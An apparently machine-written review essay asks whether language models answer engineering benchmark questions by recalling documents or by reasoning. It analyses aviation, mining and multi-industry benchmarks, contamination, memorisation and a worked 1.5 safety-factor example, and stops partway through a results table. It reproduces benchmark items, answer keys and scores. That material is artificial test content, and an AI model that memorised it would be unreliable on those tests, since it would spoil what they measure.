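# Do Language Models Recall Engineering Documents or Reason About Engineering Problems?

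## What recall and reasoning mean for an engineering question

Large language models are programs that generate text and get most of their abilities from training on very large collections of writing. Researchers test them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, called items, with known answers. Engineering benchmarks have grown large. *IndustrialKnowEval* (2026), for example, contains 43,282 items from seven industrial sectors, including aerospace, metallurgy and electric power. Models score well on many engineering tests, but what an engineer can conclude from a good score depends on how the model produced its answers.

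Engineers record values and methods in standards, specifications, regulations, operating procedures, manuals and technical reports (engineering documents, for short). Many of these documents are on the open web, where developers collect training text. According to the recall hypothesis, models do well in fields with many such documents because the documents were in their training data, and the models reproduce what they learned with little engineering reasoning. The rival reasoning hypothesis is that models work out the answer from the facts of the case.

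The recall hypothesis is plausible partly because test writers take their questions from the documents that models may be recalling. *Pre-Flight* (2026), an aviation benchmark, draws on the annexes of the International Civil Aviation Organization, US federal regulations and airport ground-safety manuals. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which mainly tests how models handle cockpit emergencies, also includes 1,200 multiple-choice items from flight manuals, regulations and the handbooks of two aircraft. A model that could recall those texts well could answer many of these items without working anything out.

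Models can reason in some settings, since they have proved new theorems. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge used the model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, according to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026). Lean is a language for computer-checked proofs, and its maintainers certified the proof as correct a day after its release, according to the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The question for engineering is therefore what a given score shows, not whether models can reason at all.

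### What engineering documents contain

A standard sets common requirements for a class of work. NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022), at 36 pages, is a typical example. It opens with its scope and defines terms such as limit load, proof test and margin of safety. The requirements follow, along with tables of minimum values and explanatory text in italics. Each of the document's 61 requirements uses the word "shall", while "should" marks good practice that a designer may decline. A specification sets requirements for one product or material, and consists largely of dimensions, tolerances and grades.

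Regulations carry the force of law and can be very short. Some sections on aircraft structure in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) are only two sentences long. Regulators explain them at greater length elsewhere. *Certification of Transport Airplane Structure* (1999), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives the text of each structural rule, its intent, its background and acceptable ways to comply. Because the circular repeats the rules, a developer who collects both documents collects the same rule twice.

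Operating procedures and manuals contain sequences of steps, such as how to isolate a mine conveyor from its power supply before anyone works on it. The order of the steps and the conditions attached to them are much of what these documents convey. In *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, Zipay, Modlin and Larsen describe a 1985 case in which an engine failed on a Boeing 747SP cruising at 41,000 feet. The crew tried to restart it at once, although the flight manual required them to descend below 30,000 feet first. The attempt failed, and the crew then lost control of the aircraft for about 30,000 feet of descent. A model that lists the restart steps correctly but leaves out the altitude limit has recalled most of the procedure without the condition that mattered in this case.

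Technical reports record what somebody measured, built or argued. The paper by Zipay and his co-authors is one, and it consists mostly of history and judgement. Industrial reports rely more on tables, which hold a significant part of their specialist knowledge, according to *Industrial-Instruction* (2026). That paper also describes models as often lacking the expertise needed for highly technical reports. If so, a "document-rich" field should mean one with many documents that developers could obtain and that models learned well, not just one with many documents.

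### A line drawn by how much the information changes

A test needs definitions that somebody can apply to a question, and a workable pair, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, supply, turns on how much the information must change on its way to the answer. Recall is producing a fact, value or procedure learned in training with little or no transformation. Reasoning is deriving an answer by combining or transforming information, through steps such as inference, calculation or comparison. (Many papers call recall "retrieval". The word is an awkward one, because it also covers fetching a document from outside the model.)

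"Little or no transformation" is a matter of degree, so the definitions describe a continuum, and most engineering work falls somewhere in the middle. For example, an engineer who checks a pillar in an underground mine recalls a strength formula, chooses the inputs, calculates the strength, and compares it with the load on the pillar. The engineer cannot do this calculation without the recalled formula.

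*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) concluded from experiments that recall and reasoning lie on a continuum. The researchers tested models on familiar tasks and on the same tasks under changed conditions. The models showed signs of overfitting to the familiar conditions, but those that did better on the familiar version mostly did better on the changed version too. The researchers took this as a sign of some degree of reasoning that transfers between the two.

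Benchmark makers often build the continuum from recall to reasoning into their tests. *IndustrialKnowEval* has four levels, with concept recall among the task types at the bottom and fault diagnosis and root-cause reasoning at the top. These labels are useful for describing the questions, but they don't show how a model reached its answers. The answer to a fault-diagnosis question may appear in the troubleshooting table of a published manual, and a model can then recall it in full.

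### One rule and the questions that it supports

A short regulation illustrates the difference between recall and reasoning. Section 25.303 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets a factor of safety of 1.5 for transport-category aeroplanes, the class that includes airliners, unless another rule specifies otherwise. Engineers multiply the limit load, the largest load they expect the structure to meet in service, by this factor to get the ultimate load. Both terms come from a neighbouring section. The wording of Section 25.303 dates from 1970 and is the same in CustomsMobile's *Factor of safety*, a copy checked in February 2026.

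In the simplest item, the model must give the safety factor, which is 1.5. It can hardly do so except by recall, because the number does not follow from any principle of mechanics. Zipay and his co-authors trace it to US Army Air Corps requirements of the early 1930s and conclude that it has no single origin but emerged as people built aeroplanes and gathered flight data.

An application item supplies a load. If the limit load on a part is 120 kN, then

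ultimate load = 1.5 × 120 kN = 180 kN.

The model has to recall the factor, recognise that it applies, and multiply. That is reasoning by the definition, though very little of it.

A two-step item adds a strength. Suppose that the part can carry 198 kN before it fails. Engineers express the spare strength as a margin of safety, which is the allowable load divided by the product of limit load and factor, minus one:

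margin = 198 / (120 × 1.5) − 1 = 198/180 − 1 = 0.10.

The part passes with a margin of 10 percent. NASA's standard also gives this formula, but without brackets around the product. Anyone who evaluates it strictly from left to right divides 198 by 120, multiplies by 1.5, subtracts one and gets 1.475, a margin of almost 150 percent. So a model could reproduce the formula perfectly and still need to understand what a margin is to use it correctly.

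The altered-rule item states a rule different from the real one and asks the model to apply it. Under a hypothetical code with a factor of 1.4, the same limit load gives an ultimate load of 168 kN, and the margin of the same part rises to about 0.18. A model that answers 180 kN has used the remembered factor instead of the stated one. This is the most revealing wrong answer in the set because it indicates what caused the error. The item must make clear that the code is hypothetical, or a model might reasonably take 1.4 for a misprint and correct it.

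The choice of 1.4 is flawed because NASA's standard sets the same ultimate design factor for metallic spaceflight structures, so the "hypothetical" code resembles a real one that a model may also recall. A factor of 1.37, which gives 164.4 kN, would be safer. A correct answer on either version is modest evidence, because it takes only one multiplication with a number given in the question.

The second sentence of section 25.303 provides the basis for a subtler test question that doesn't require an invented code. Where a rule already states a loading condition as an ultimate load, the designer need not apply the factor of safety again unless a rule requires it. If a question gives an ultimate load of 120 kN and asks what load the structure must withstand without failing, the correct answer is 120 kN. A model that has learned only to multiply aircraft loads by 1.5 will answer 180 kN.

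### Four things that a correct answer can reflect

A model may have learned the rule, memorised its wording, or been trained on the test question, or it may have access to the document while it answers. People describe all four cases as "it was in the training data", but each needs a different test.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, count a fact as known only if a model answers correctly across different phrasings and in both directions. For section 25.303, the model would have to give the safety factor when asked for it and name the section when asked which rule for airliners sets a factor of 1.5. They test separately whether a model has encoded a fact, by giving it the original passage up to the missing fact. On 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, the leading models encoded 95 to 98 percent but failed to recall 25 to 33 percent when they did not generate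 intermediate steps. A wrong answer about a regulation is therefore weak evidence that the regulation was missing from the training data.

*The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) defines verbatim memorisation as exact reproduction of training text. Section 25.303 is useful for testing this because it contains a grammatical error, "limit load which are considered external loads". Zipay and his co-authors quote the sentence with "limit loads" in the plural and without "of safety" after "factor". A model that reproduces the error when continuing the sentence has probably memorised the official text, while one that produces their version may have learned it from a paper like theirs. Neither result shows whether the model can apply the rule.

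A model can also know a rule without having memorised its wording. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) trained models on news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries and other kinds of text about invented events. The models very often learned the facts without memorising the passages. Training on bare structured lists of the facts improved their answers least, and more varied documents worked better. The 1.5 factor appears in varied documents too. The eCFR (the US government's online edition of its regulations) includes it in the FAA's rules for smaller aeroplanes and in the rules for large helicopters, and papers and guidance discuss it. We would therefore expect models to know it well, and to know much less about a limit that appears only in a single mine's operating procedure.

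Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) extends the definition to paraphrases, translations and discussions of the questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) also counts semantic duplicates, which are training examples that are worded differently from a test item but where learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item. A textbook exercise that turns a limit load of 100 kN into an ultimate load of 150 kN would be a semantic duplicate of the 120 kN item. Filters that look for matching text miss nearly all such duplicates. On two programming benchmarks, no single standard method that the researchers tried removed more than 6.5 percent of the duplicates they had found.

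A model trained on section 25.303 is not contaminated in this sense, because the regulation is not a test question and the model has studied it as a human candidate would. But *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of how well benchmarks measure what they aim to measure, warns that memorised partial answers and closely related material can also undermine a result when it matters how the model reached its answer. The review recommends checking whether a benchmark's source documents appear in common training collections, which seems like the least that the maker of an engineering test should do.

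Document search means fetching text from outside the model while it answers. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) introduced the name for a system that combined a trained model's internal memory with an external store of text that people could inspect and update. A model with search can answer correctly about a regulation that was not in its training data, and its score then depends partly on the quality of the search. Evaluators can remove the effect of search by testing a model closed-book, without the relevant document, and open-book, with the document supplied in the prompt.

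### What each explanation predicts

The two hypotheses predict different results when an evaluator changes the test, for example by using variants or extended thinking. A variant is a rewritten item that keeps some features of the original and changes others, such as its numbers. In extended thinking, the model generates intermediate steps before its answer, either because the evaluator prompts it to (chain of thought) or through a built-in thinking mode.

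| Change to the test | If recall explains the score | If reasoning explains the score |
|---|---|---|
| Altered numbers | Accuracy falls, because the remembered answer no longer fits | Accuracy holds, apart from slips in arithmetic |
| Supplied document | Look-up items improve where training left a gap; items with several steps stay wrong | Items with several steps improve too, once the missing fact is in the prompt |
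| Extended thinking | Little changes, since there is nothing to work out | Items with several steps improve most |
| Unpublished problems | Accuracy drops sharply | Accuracy holds where the problem rests on principles that the model knows |

These predictions describe pure cases, and real models will give mixed results. Changing the numbers in a question detects only recall of finished answers. If the limit load changes from 120 to 137 kN, a model that remembers the answer "180" fails, but a model that remembers the factor 1.5 and can multiply still gets 205.5 kN. Altered-rule items are meant to detect this second kind of dependence on memory.

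If supplying a document does not change a model's score, the model may already have known the rule, or it may be unable to use what it reads. To tell which, the evaluator needs the model's closed-book score on the plain recall item.

The prediction about extended thinking is the most doubtful. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested models with thinking switched on and off, and found that it helped even though most of the questions were simple factual ones that required no step-by-step reasoning. Part of the benefit came from extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy still rose from 20.6 to 26.2 percent on one set of questions and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on another, compared with no thinking at all. More of the benefit came from the model listing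 related facts, which made the right one easier to produce. Calderon and colleagues similarly found that thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly.

Both studies used general knowledge, and their results may not hold for engineering values. Still, a gain from extended thinking is not by itself evidence of reasoning. The evaluator needs to compare the gain on multi-step items with the gain on recall items about the same rules. Gekhman and colleagues tried a similar comparison and found no clear extra benefit for more complex questions, but they had few such questions and did not match them to simple questions about the same facts.

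Unpublished problems are the cleanest test of whether a model is recalling an exact question. But a new problem can still share its whole structure with an old exercise, as the 120 kN item does with the textbook's 100 kN one. New problems may also be harder than old ones, so a drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the model relied on recall. A fair comparison pairs each new problem with a published one of the same difficulty, and someone other than the model has to judge whether the difficulty is the same.

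## How scores differ between engineering fields

We found no study showing that models are unusually good at aerospace and mining. One version of the recall hypothesis starts from this claim about the two fields, which produce many standards, regulations and procedures. Several benchmarks include questions from one field or the other, but their results are mixed, and most of the differences between fields are too small to distinguish from chance.

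The recall hypothesis depends on how well a model does at aerospace compared with other engineering fields, not compared with human experts. If the model does equally well in every field, its aerospace score gives no reason to suspect that it is recalling aerospace documents in particular.

*LLMs for Engineering* (2025), a paper about designing model rockets, comes closest to stating the premise. The researchers credit leading models with "impressive baseline knowledge of engineering principles", but they don't compare fields, and they describe the use of models in aerospace and other physical engineering as underdeveloped next to software. In September 2025, MITRE (2025), a non-profit research organisation that works with the FAA, announced a benchmark for aerospace language tasks. MITRE calls for thorough testing before anyone builds models into aerospace systems, but gives no scores in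 the announcement. We therefore have to check the premise against benchmarks that report scores.

### Aviation rules and ground operations

*Pre-Flight* gives the most detailed results for aviation. Alex Brooker, its lead author, wrote the 300 multiple-choice questions with a small group of people who had worked in air traffic management, ground operations and commercial flying. By the end of June 2026, he and co-author Tim Hughes had results for 44 models, each from a single run. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, answered 82.7 percent of the questions correctly.

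Brooker and Hughes compare this score with an expert score of about 95 percent. The expert score is a weak basis for comparison because it comes from a small, self-selected group of visitors to an aviation conference, who answered only some of the questions under uncontrolled conditions. Experts probably do score higher, but the 12-point gap is not a reliable estimate of the difference.

About half of the questions concern airport ground operations, and most of the rest concern international and US regulations rather than aerospace engineering in the usual sense. A high score would suggest that a model knows how people operate aircraft safely, but not that it can design aircraft.

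For a closer analysis, Brooker and Hughes used the 31 models they had tested on the current version of the questions. The table shows these models' average failure rate in each category.

| Category | Questions | Mean failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Airport ground operations | 152 | 22.7% |
| Rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | 85 | 23.5% |
| US regulations | 51 | 53.0% |
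| Aviation trivia | 8 | 30.2% |
| Complex ground scenarios | 4 | 33.9% |

The trivia and scenario categories are too small to interpret. The comparison between ICAO rules and US regulations is more interesting because Brooker and Hughes offer an explanation close to the recall hypothesis. They suggest that aviation's open documentation culture has put much of the international material into training data, which they write would help explain why "even small, older models score above 70% overall".

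Their results give that last claim little support. GPT-4o Mini reached 73.3 percent, but GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 64.0, Llama 3 8B 66.0, Claude 3 Haiku 68.3 and Gemma 2 9B 62.3. These scores are all far above the 20 to 25 percent expected from guessing, so the small models learned something relevant.

The US regulations are a bigger problem for the explanation that publishing a document is enough to produce good scores. They are public too, and come from the same Title 14 as the safety-factor rule, but models failed on them more than twice as often as on the ICAO rules.

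Faulty questions account for part of the difference. All 31 models failed the same nine questions, eight of them about US regulations. Brooker and Hughes inspected the nine and found two wrong answer keys, one on the definition of "operational control" and one on who must brief the pilot in command. With the keys corrected, all but one of the models got these two right. A few more keys may also be wrong, and four other US questions refer to FAA figures that the text-only prompt leaves out.

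But faulty questions can't explain the whole gap. If we drop the eight US questions that every model failed, the failure rate on the other 43 is still about 44 percent. If we also drop the four with missing figures, it is about 40 percent, well above the rate for ICAO rules.

A better explanation would consider how often a rule appears in training text, and in how many forms, instead of whether it is public. This would fit the experiment by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, in which models learned facts best from varied documents. Many manuals and courses repeat the basics of ramp safety, but a detail of the US airline rules may appear in little besides the regulation.

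The results on one question about safety cones are consistent with this. The source manual requires a cone under the aircraft's tail on arrival. Nearly all the models chose a cone at each wingtip, which is common practice but not what the manual requires. The models may well have been recalling something other than this manual. Test writers can deliberately produce the same kind of error by altering a rule in a question.

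Questions about ground safety may also be easier to guess, because the most cautious option is often right. A model could then score well without recalling the manual or working through the situation. An evaluator could check this by showing models the answer options without the questions.

Brooker and Hughes also classified about 181 of the questions (60.3 percent) as requiring reasoning and the other 119 or so as requiring only recall. The models failed 30.1 percent of the reasoning questions and 25.9 percent of the recall questions. Brooker and Hughes conclude that the models have the most difficulty with questions that need several steps of reasoning.

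The data can't support that conclusion. Because all 31 models answered the same questions, the precision of the comparison depends on the number of questions rather than the number of models. Nearly every model answered some questions correctly, and almost none could answer others, so a different selection of 300 could have given a noticeably different gap. From the published spread of difficulty, we estimate a standard error of about 3.6 points for a gap of about 4 points. A test would need roughly 900 questions of each type to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of this size.

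The gap could also come entirely from the US regulations. If 41 of the 51 US questions tested reasoning and 10 tested recall, and the type of question made no difference to the models, the high failure rate on US rules would be enough to produce the observed failure rates of 30.1 and 25.9 percent. This split is hypothetical, but it shows why the recall and reasoning questions should cover the same rules.

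The best score rose from about 75 percent in early 2025 to 82.7 percent in 2026. The questions have been public since March 2025, and people had downloaded them more than 11,000 times by June 2026, so newer models may have trained on them. Brooker and Hughes acknowledge that they can't rule this out. They are preparing a harder, private set of questions, which should help show how much of the improvement is real.

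### Mining and petroleum

There is much less evidence about mining. We found only one test on mining alone, from the University of the Philippines. In *Human-Referenced Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Arranz (2026) gave eight models 100 questions from an introductory course. The questions cover the whole life of a mine, from exploration and underground methods to mining law and rehabilitation. Instructors wrote them for quizzes and exams and never posted them online, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training.

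Arranz ran each model three times and compared its average score with the scores of 100 students who had taken the same assessment. GPT-5 averaged 79.0, Gemini 2.5 78.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 77.3. The students averaged 68.5, with scores from 29 to 95. The three leading models did about as well as a student in the top fifth of the group. Gemini 1.0, from December 2023, averaged 50.7.

These are good results, but they don't show that models are especially strong in mining, because the study doesn't compare mining with any other field and the questions are introductory. Some of the students were studying metallurgical engineering or geology rather than mining. The questions were private, but standard textbooks cover most of what an introductory course teaches, so a model could recall the method for choosing a stope (an underground excavation from which miners extract ore) without having seen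 the question.

The comparison between question types is more relevant to whether models recall or reason. Arranz compared questions that test memory and understanding with questions that require application or analysis, including numerical problems. If models were mainly recalling facts, they should do worse on the second group. Arranz found no significant association between accuracy and question type for seven of the eight models. For GPT-5 the p-value was 0.98, so the data showed almost no sign of a difference.

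The exception was GPT-4, with a p-value of 0.035. If the eight tests are independent, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 by luck is about one in three. Arranz cautions that the result might not remain significant after a correction for multiple tests.

The lack of a difference in the other models is also weak evidence, because 100 questions is a small sample. Even if half of them were numerical, the gap between the two groups would have to be about 16 points to be statistically significant for a model as accurate as GPT-5. A moderate weakness in calculation could easily go unnoticed. Still, the study does not support the idea that current models can answer factual questions about mining but fail the numerical ones.

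Petroleum engineering is the nearest extractive field with its own benchmark. *PetroBench* (2026) has 1,200 questions on production, reservoir and drilling engineering. Some are multiple-choice or true/false, and others ask for definitions or short answers. Models did better on the written answers than on the fixed-option questions. The researchers interpret this gap as a weakness in distinguishing precise facts.

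This result is a little surprising if models succeed by recalling documents, because they should then do well on true/false questions about documented facts. But it may reflect the marking as much as the models' ability, since a grader may accept a roughly correct definition, while a true/false answer can't earn partial credit.

### Aerospace and mining beside other fields

Comparing models' relative strength across fields requires one benchmark that covers many fields in the same format. The best match is *SuperGPQA* (Du, Yao, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which has 26,529 graduate-level multiple-choice questions from 285 subfields. The questions have nearly ten options on average, so random guessing yields about 10 percent accuracy. The table shows accuracy in selected engineering fields for OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, two of the stronger models of early 2025.

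| Field | o1 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 69.3% | 71.2% |
| Mechanical | 67.1% | 67.6% |
| Nuclear | 63.6% | 62.6% |
| Mining | 63.0% | 68.0% |
| Petroleum and natural gas | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| All engineering | 59.2% | 60.3% |
| Aerospace | 56.3% | 57.1% |
| Metallurgical | 54.9% | 58.8% |
| Naval architecture and ocean | 52.2% | 52.2% |

DeepSeek-R1-Zero and o1 both scored above their engineering averages in mining and below them in aerospace, but none of these four differences is statistically significant. The mining scores are based on about 100 questions and the aerospace scores on about 119, so each has a standard error of nearly 5 points. In the subfield of mining and safety engineering, DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 70 percent and o1 scored 60 percent, a difference of five questions out of 50.

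Not all models have the advantage in mining either. Another model in the same results scored about 51 percent in mining and 56 percent in engineering as a whole. Engineering ranks seventh of the benchmark's 13 disciplines, behind law and medicine, with an average accuracy of 53.9 percent among the ten best models in each discipline.

Some differences between fields are too large to be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 75.3 percent in control engineering and 54.2 percent in civil engineering. The related model DeepSeek-R1 scored 80.5 and 56.2 percent. Civil engineers rely heavily on building codes and design standards, while control engineering is largely applied mathematics. If high scores came mainly from recalling written rules, we would expect the models to score higher in civil engineering.

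This comparison is only moderate evidence against a simple recall hypothesis. The civil engineering questions may come from textbook mechanics and have little to do with building codes. Control problems often follow standard patterns, and a model may have seen thousands of worked examples, so a high score in a mathematical field doesn't rule out recall of solution methods.

How Du and colleagues selected their questions makes small differences even harder to interpret. After collecting candidates, they used leading models' answers to filter out easy ones. If models had been very good at mining engineering because they remembered mining documents, this step would have removed many of the mining questions they could answer. The filter therefore tends to hide the strength claimed in the premise.

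### Results from newer models

Newer models score much higher on many tests than those of early 2025. Three later sets of results compare engineering fields, and none shows a general advantage in aerospace.

*EngTrace* (2025) tested eleven models, including some from 2026, on engineering problems built from templates. It compared each model's results between every pair of engineering branches, for a total of 110 comparisons. After correction for the number of comparisons, the only significant difference was that the small open model gpt-oss-20b did better in electrical than in civil engineering. The weakest branch varied from model to model.

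*EngTrace* has 30 templates per branch, too few to detect small differences between fields. Depending on the comparison, a gap of 3 to 19 points could be sampling noise. The five best models scored above 88 percent in every domain, which rules out large differences between fields for those models but not modest ones.

*SimuVerity* (2026) tests models on a more practical task, working as agents to build simulations in Simulink, a program in which engineers represent a system as a diagram of connected blocks. On the aerospace tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 47.2, GPT-5.5 35.3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 15.6. Aerospace and automotive engineering were among DeepSeek's weakest domains, but it did relatively well in robotics and fluid systems. GPT-5.5 was relatively strong in thermal, robotics, biomedical and fluid systems.

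Aerospace is not a common strength among these models, although we would expect it to be if public aerospace documents gave them all a similar advantage. But building a working simulation depends on much more than knowing what the documents contain, so these results are weak evidence of how well models answer questions about aerospace rules.

*EngIntervene* (2026) combines text with images and asks models to choose changes to engineering designs. On one of its task types, Claude completed 7 of 34 aerospace items (20.6 percent) and GPT-5.4 completed 3 (8.8 percent). In mechanical design, each model completed 22.2 percent of the items. GPT-5.4 looks much weaker in aerospace than in mechanical design, while Claude looks about equally good at both. The researchers warn against using these figures to rank the fields by difficulty, which is sensible given how few items there are.

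*IndustrialKnowEval*, which has a much larger set of questions, places aerospace in the middle of seven industries. Together, the benchmarks suggest that models have useful knowledge of aerospace and mining but no consistent advantage in those fields. Anyone who thinks models are unusually strong there may be comparing the results with their own expectations, or asking questions whose answers are easy to look up.

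### Why field averages cannot settle the question

Even a large and reliable difference in scores between two fields would not show that models recall documents in one and reason in the other, because the fields differ in many other ways that could affect them.

The mix of questions is the simplest problem. Suppose that a model answers 90 percent of recall questions and 60 percent of multi-step questions correctly, whatever the field. If 80 percent of the mining questions test recall, the model will score

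0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84 percent.

If only 30 percent of the civil engineering questions test recall, it will score

0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 60 = 69 percent.

The model appears to be 15 points better at mining, although it is equally able in both fields. The share of questions that require calculation varies widely in practice. In *SuperGPQA*, it is 55 percent for engineering and 3 percent for medicine.

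Difficulty varies as well, even among questions of the same type. GPT-5 scored 79 percent on the mining questions from the Philippines, which come from an introductory course, while o1 scored 63 percent on the graduate-level mining questions in *SuperGPQA*. Because the difficulty differs, these scores can't be used to measure how much models improved at mining between early and late 2025. Technical limits can also distort a score. In *EngTrace*, GLM-5.3 returned 99 empty responses because it reached its output limit. It ranks seventh of eleven if these count as failures and first if they don't.

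Errors in the answer keys are harder to deal with, because they can look like errors by the models. On some questions in *Pre-Flight*, almost all the models agreed on an answer that the key marked as wrong, and in at least two cases the models were right. Du and colleagues found similar agreement while checking their questions, but often concluded that the models were wrong. Leading models had given the same wrong answers as online exercise sites, sometimes with the same working, apparently because they had memorised faulty solutions.

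When many models agree on an answer marked wrong, the answer key may be wrong, or the models may all have learned the same mistake. Someone has to check the governing document to find out which. Errors in the key can distort comparisons between fields because they cluster. In *Pre-Flight*, they were concentrated in the questions on US regulations, where they made the models' scores too low.

*SuperGPQA* also includes questions that annotators translated into English from other languages. A model that learned a rule in Chinese may find it harder to recall when the question is in English, even if it could reason about the rule equally well in both languages. A field with more translated questions could therefore have lower scores for reasons unrelated to engineering.

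The recall hypothesis concerns a model's exposure to engineering documents in training, which none of these benchmarks measures. The number of public documents is a poor substitute, since other texts may quote a restricted document widely. Models may also have seen the test questions themselves. Nearly half of the questions in *EngIntervene* come from professional qualification and licensing exams with official answers or marking schemes. If those exams are online, a high score in a field with many published exams could reflect contamination rather than knowledge of the field's standards.

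Researchers could in principle adjust statistically for the differences between fields, but they would need many fields and separate measures of difficulty and exposure for each question. With only two fields, aerospace and mining, they cannot tell which of those differences caused a difference in scores. It is much easier to compare the same model's answers to recall and reasoning questions about the same rules within one field.

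## Scores on recall and reasoning questions, with and without extended thinking

Researchers have two main ways to compare recall with reasoning within one field. They can label each question by the kind of thinking it should require and compare a model's scores across the labels. A model that recalls documents but reasons poorly should do well on the recall questions and badly on the others. They can also run the model on the same questions with and without extended thinking. If the questions require reasoning, its answers should improve with extended thinking.

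Neither comparison is conclusive. Labeling a question as recall or reasoning doesn't show how a model reached its answer, and Gekhman and colleagues found that thinking also improves recall of simple facts.

### Four levels written from the same documents

*IndustrialKnowEval*, from November 2026, is a very large example of the first design and also tries the second. It draws on 12,151 public texts (standards, specifications, research papers and textbooks) from aerospace, electric power, metallurgy, chemicals, petroleum, automotive and rail. A script split each document into sections, and a language model picked out the important facts, steps and parameters. Alibaba's model Qwen-Plus then used each text to write one question and answer for each level.

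The instructions to Qwen-Plus defined the levels. Memory items ask for a term, value or category. Comprehension items ask what a formula, function or sequence of steps means. Both types have four options and one right answer. Reasoning items have at least two right options, and a model gets credit only if it picks exactly the right set. Application items are open questions, for example about the root cause of a fault, and a judge model scores each answer from 1 to 10 against the reference answer.

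This produced 48,604 questions. Automatic checks removed 3,100 of them and human reviewers removed another 2,222, including 745 that depended too heavily on the source document. The remaining 43,282 make up the benchmark.

Some of the labels poorly describe the thinking involved. One aerospace question at the reasoning level is about what dust-like carbon could do to a spacecraft entering Titan's atmosphere. An engineer who has never seen the source can work out that the carbon might coat the heat shield, react with it or obscure the sensors.

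Another item at the same level asks which factors a TOPSIS analysis (a method for ranking options against several criteria) identified as key threats to underground mine safety. The options are the state of the mine's six major systems, its geology, workplace management and employees' health. All four are plausible threats, but the correct answer leaves out employees' health because one particular study did, so this is a recall item about an obscure fact by the definitions used here. Fourteen of the 18 models got it wrong.

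A model can also score poorly on an application question for reasons that have little to do with applying knowledge. In one question, it must explain why a peak labelled "c=0" has grown stronger in an infrared spectrum. The reference answer concerns the carbonyl bond, C=O, which is printed with a zero in the question. GPT-5's answer treated the label as a frequency near zero, attributed the stronger peak to the instrument, and scored 2 out of 10.

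### Industry scores and the mix of questions

In the main test, the 18 models ran with thinking off or at its lowest level, where they had such a setting. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol came first with 0.829 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-5 came second with 0.769. The table gives the average score of all 18 models in each industry.

| Industry | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 0.759 |
| Automotive | 0.699 |
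| Petroleum | 0.658 |
| Chemicals | 0.653 |
| Aerospace (Chinese questions) | 0.648 |
| Rail | 0.647 |
| Metallurgy | 0.595 |

Every model scored highest in power and lowest in metallurgy, which chance can't explain. The differences among petroleum, chemicals, aerospace and rail are less informative because their scores are about one point apart.

The aerospace figure leaves out the English questions, on which most models did better. GPT-5 scored 0.824 in English and 0.755 in Chinese, and the small model Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.571 and 0.407. GPT-5's gap between languages is larger than the average gap between aerospace and automotive. The English and Chinese sets may also differ in their source documents, so language may not be the only cause.

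Metallurgy's low score comes partly from its mix of questions. In metallurgy, 43 percent of the memory items ask for a specific value, compared with 8 percent in power, and models do poorly on such items in every industry. The researchers recalculated the scores as if every industry had the same mix of task types within each level. On the three levels with fixed options, this reduced metallurgy's gap to the average of the other industries by about 40 percent, from 9.1 to 5.4 points.

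Models did about as well on value questions in metallurgy (0.485) as elsewhere (0.487). The rest of the gap comes mainly from questions about concepts and processes.

### The capability gap

To compare the upper two levels with the lower two, *IndustrialKnowEval* defines an Industrial Cognitive Capability Gap:

gap = 1 − H / F

F is the average of the memory and comprehension scores, and H is the average of the reasoning and application scores. For GPT-5, F is 0.8151 and H is 0.7224, so

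gap = 1 − 0.7224 / 0.8151 = 0.114.

The paper gives 0.113 because it calculates the gap for each industry and then averages the gaps. GPT-5's score is about 11 percent lower on the upper levels than on the lower levels. If models mostly recalled and could hardly reason, we would expect a much larger drop.

But the gap is a poor measure of reasoning, because it depends on scores at the lower levels as much as at the upper ones. GPT-6 Sol scores higher than GPT-5 on both halves (0.913 and 0.744) but has a larger gap (0.186). Llama 3.1 8B has a smaller gap than Qwen3-14B (0.196 against 0.257) mainly because its scores at the lower levels are so low.

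The gap between recall and application scores also depends on which model marks the application answers. GPT-5 has the smallest gap of all the models when Qwen-Plus is the judge. When GPT-6 Sol is the judge, GPT-5's gap grows to 0.238 and GPT-6 Sol has the smallest, at 0.175. Relative to Qwen-Plus, GPT-6 Sol marks its own answers about 0.2 higher than those of GPT-5 and GPT-4.1. Three human experts marked a sample of 50 answers, and their average mark fell between those of the two judges.

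### The order of the levels depends on the marking

In the full benchmark, models averaged 0.704 on memory, 0.779 on comprehension, 0.507 on reasoning and 0.686 on application. Reasoning scores were the lowest, but the levels are not directly comparable because each has its own format, and some formats are harder than others. A model that guesses would get 25 percent on questions with four options and one right answer, but only about 9 percent on reasoning items, where it must pick the correct set from 11 possible sets of two or more options.

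To remove this problem, the researchers built two smaller tests with 350 items per level. One has only four-option questions with a single right answer, and the other has only open questions. They marked the open answers in two ways, with partial credit or with an all-or-nothing rule that requires every key point.

| Format and marking | Memory | Comprehension | Reasoning | Application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
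| Full benchmark, mixed formats | 0.704 | 0.779 | 0.507 | 0.686 |
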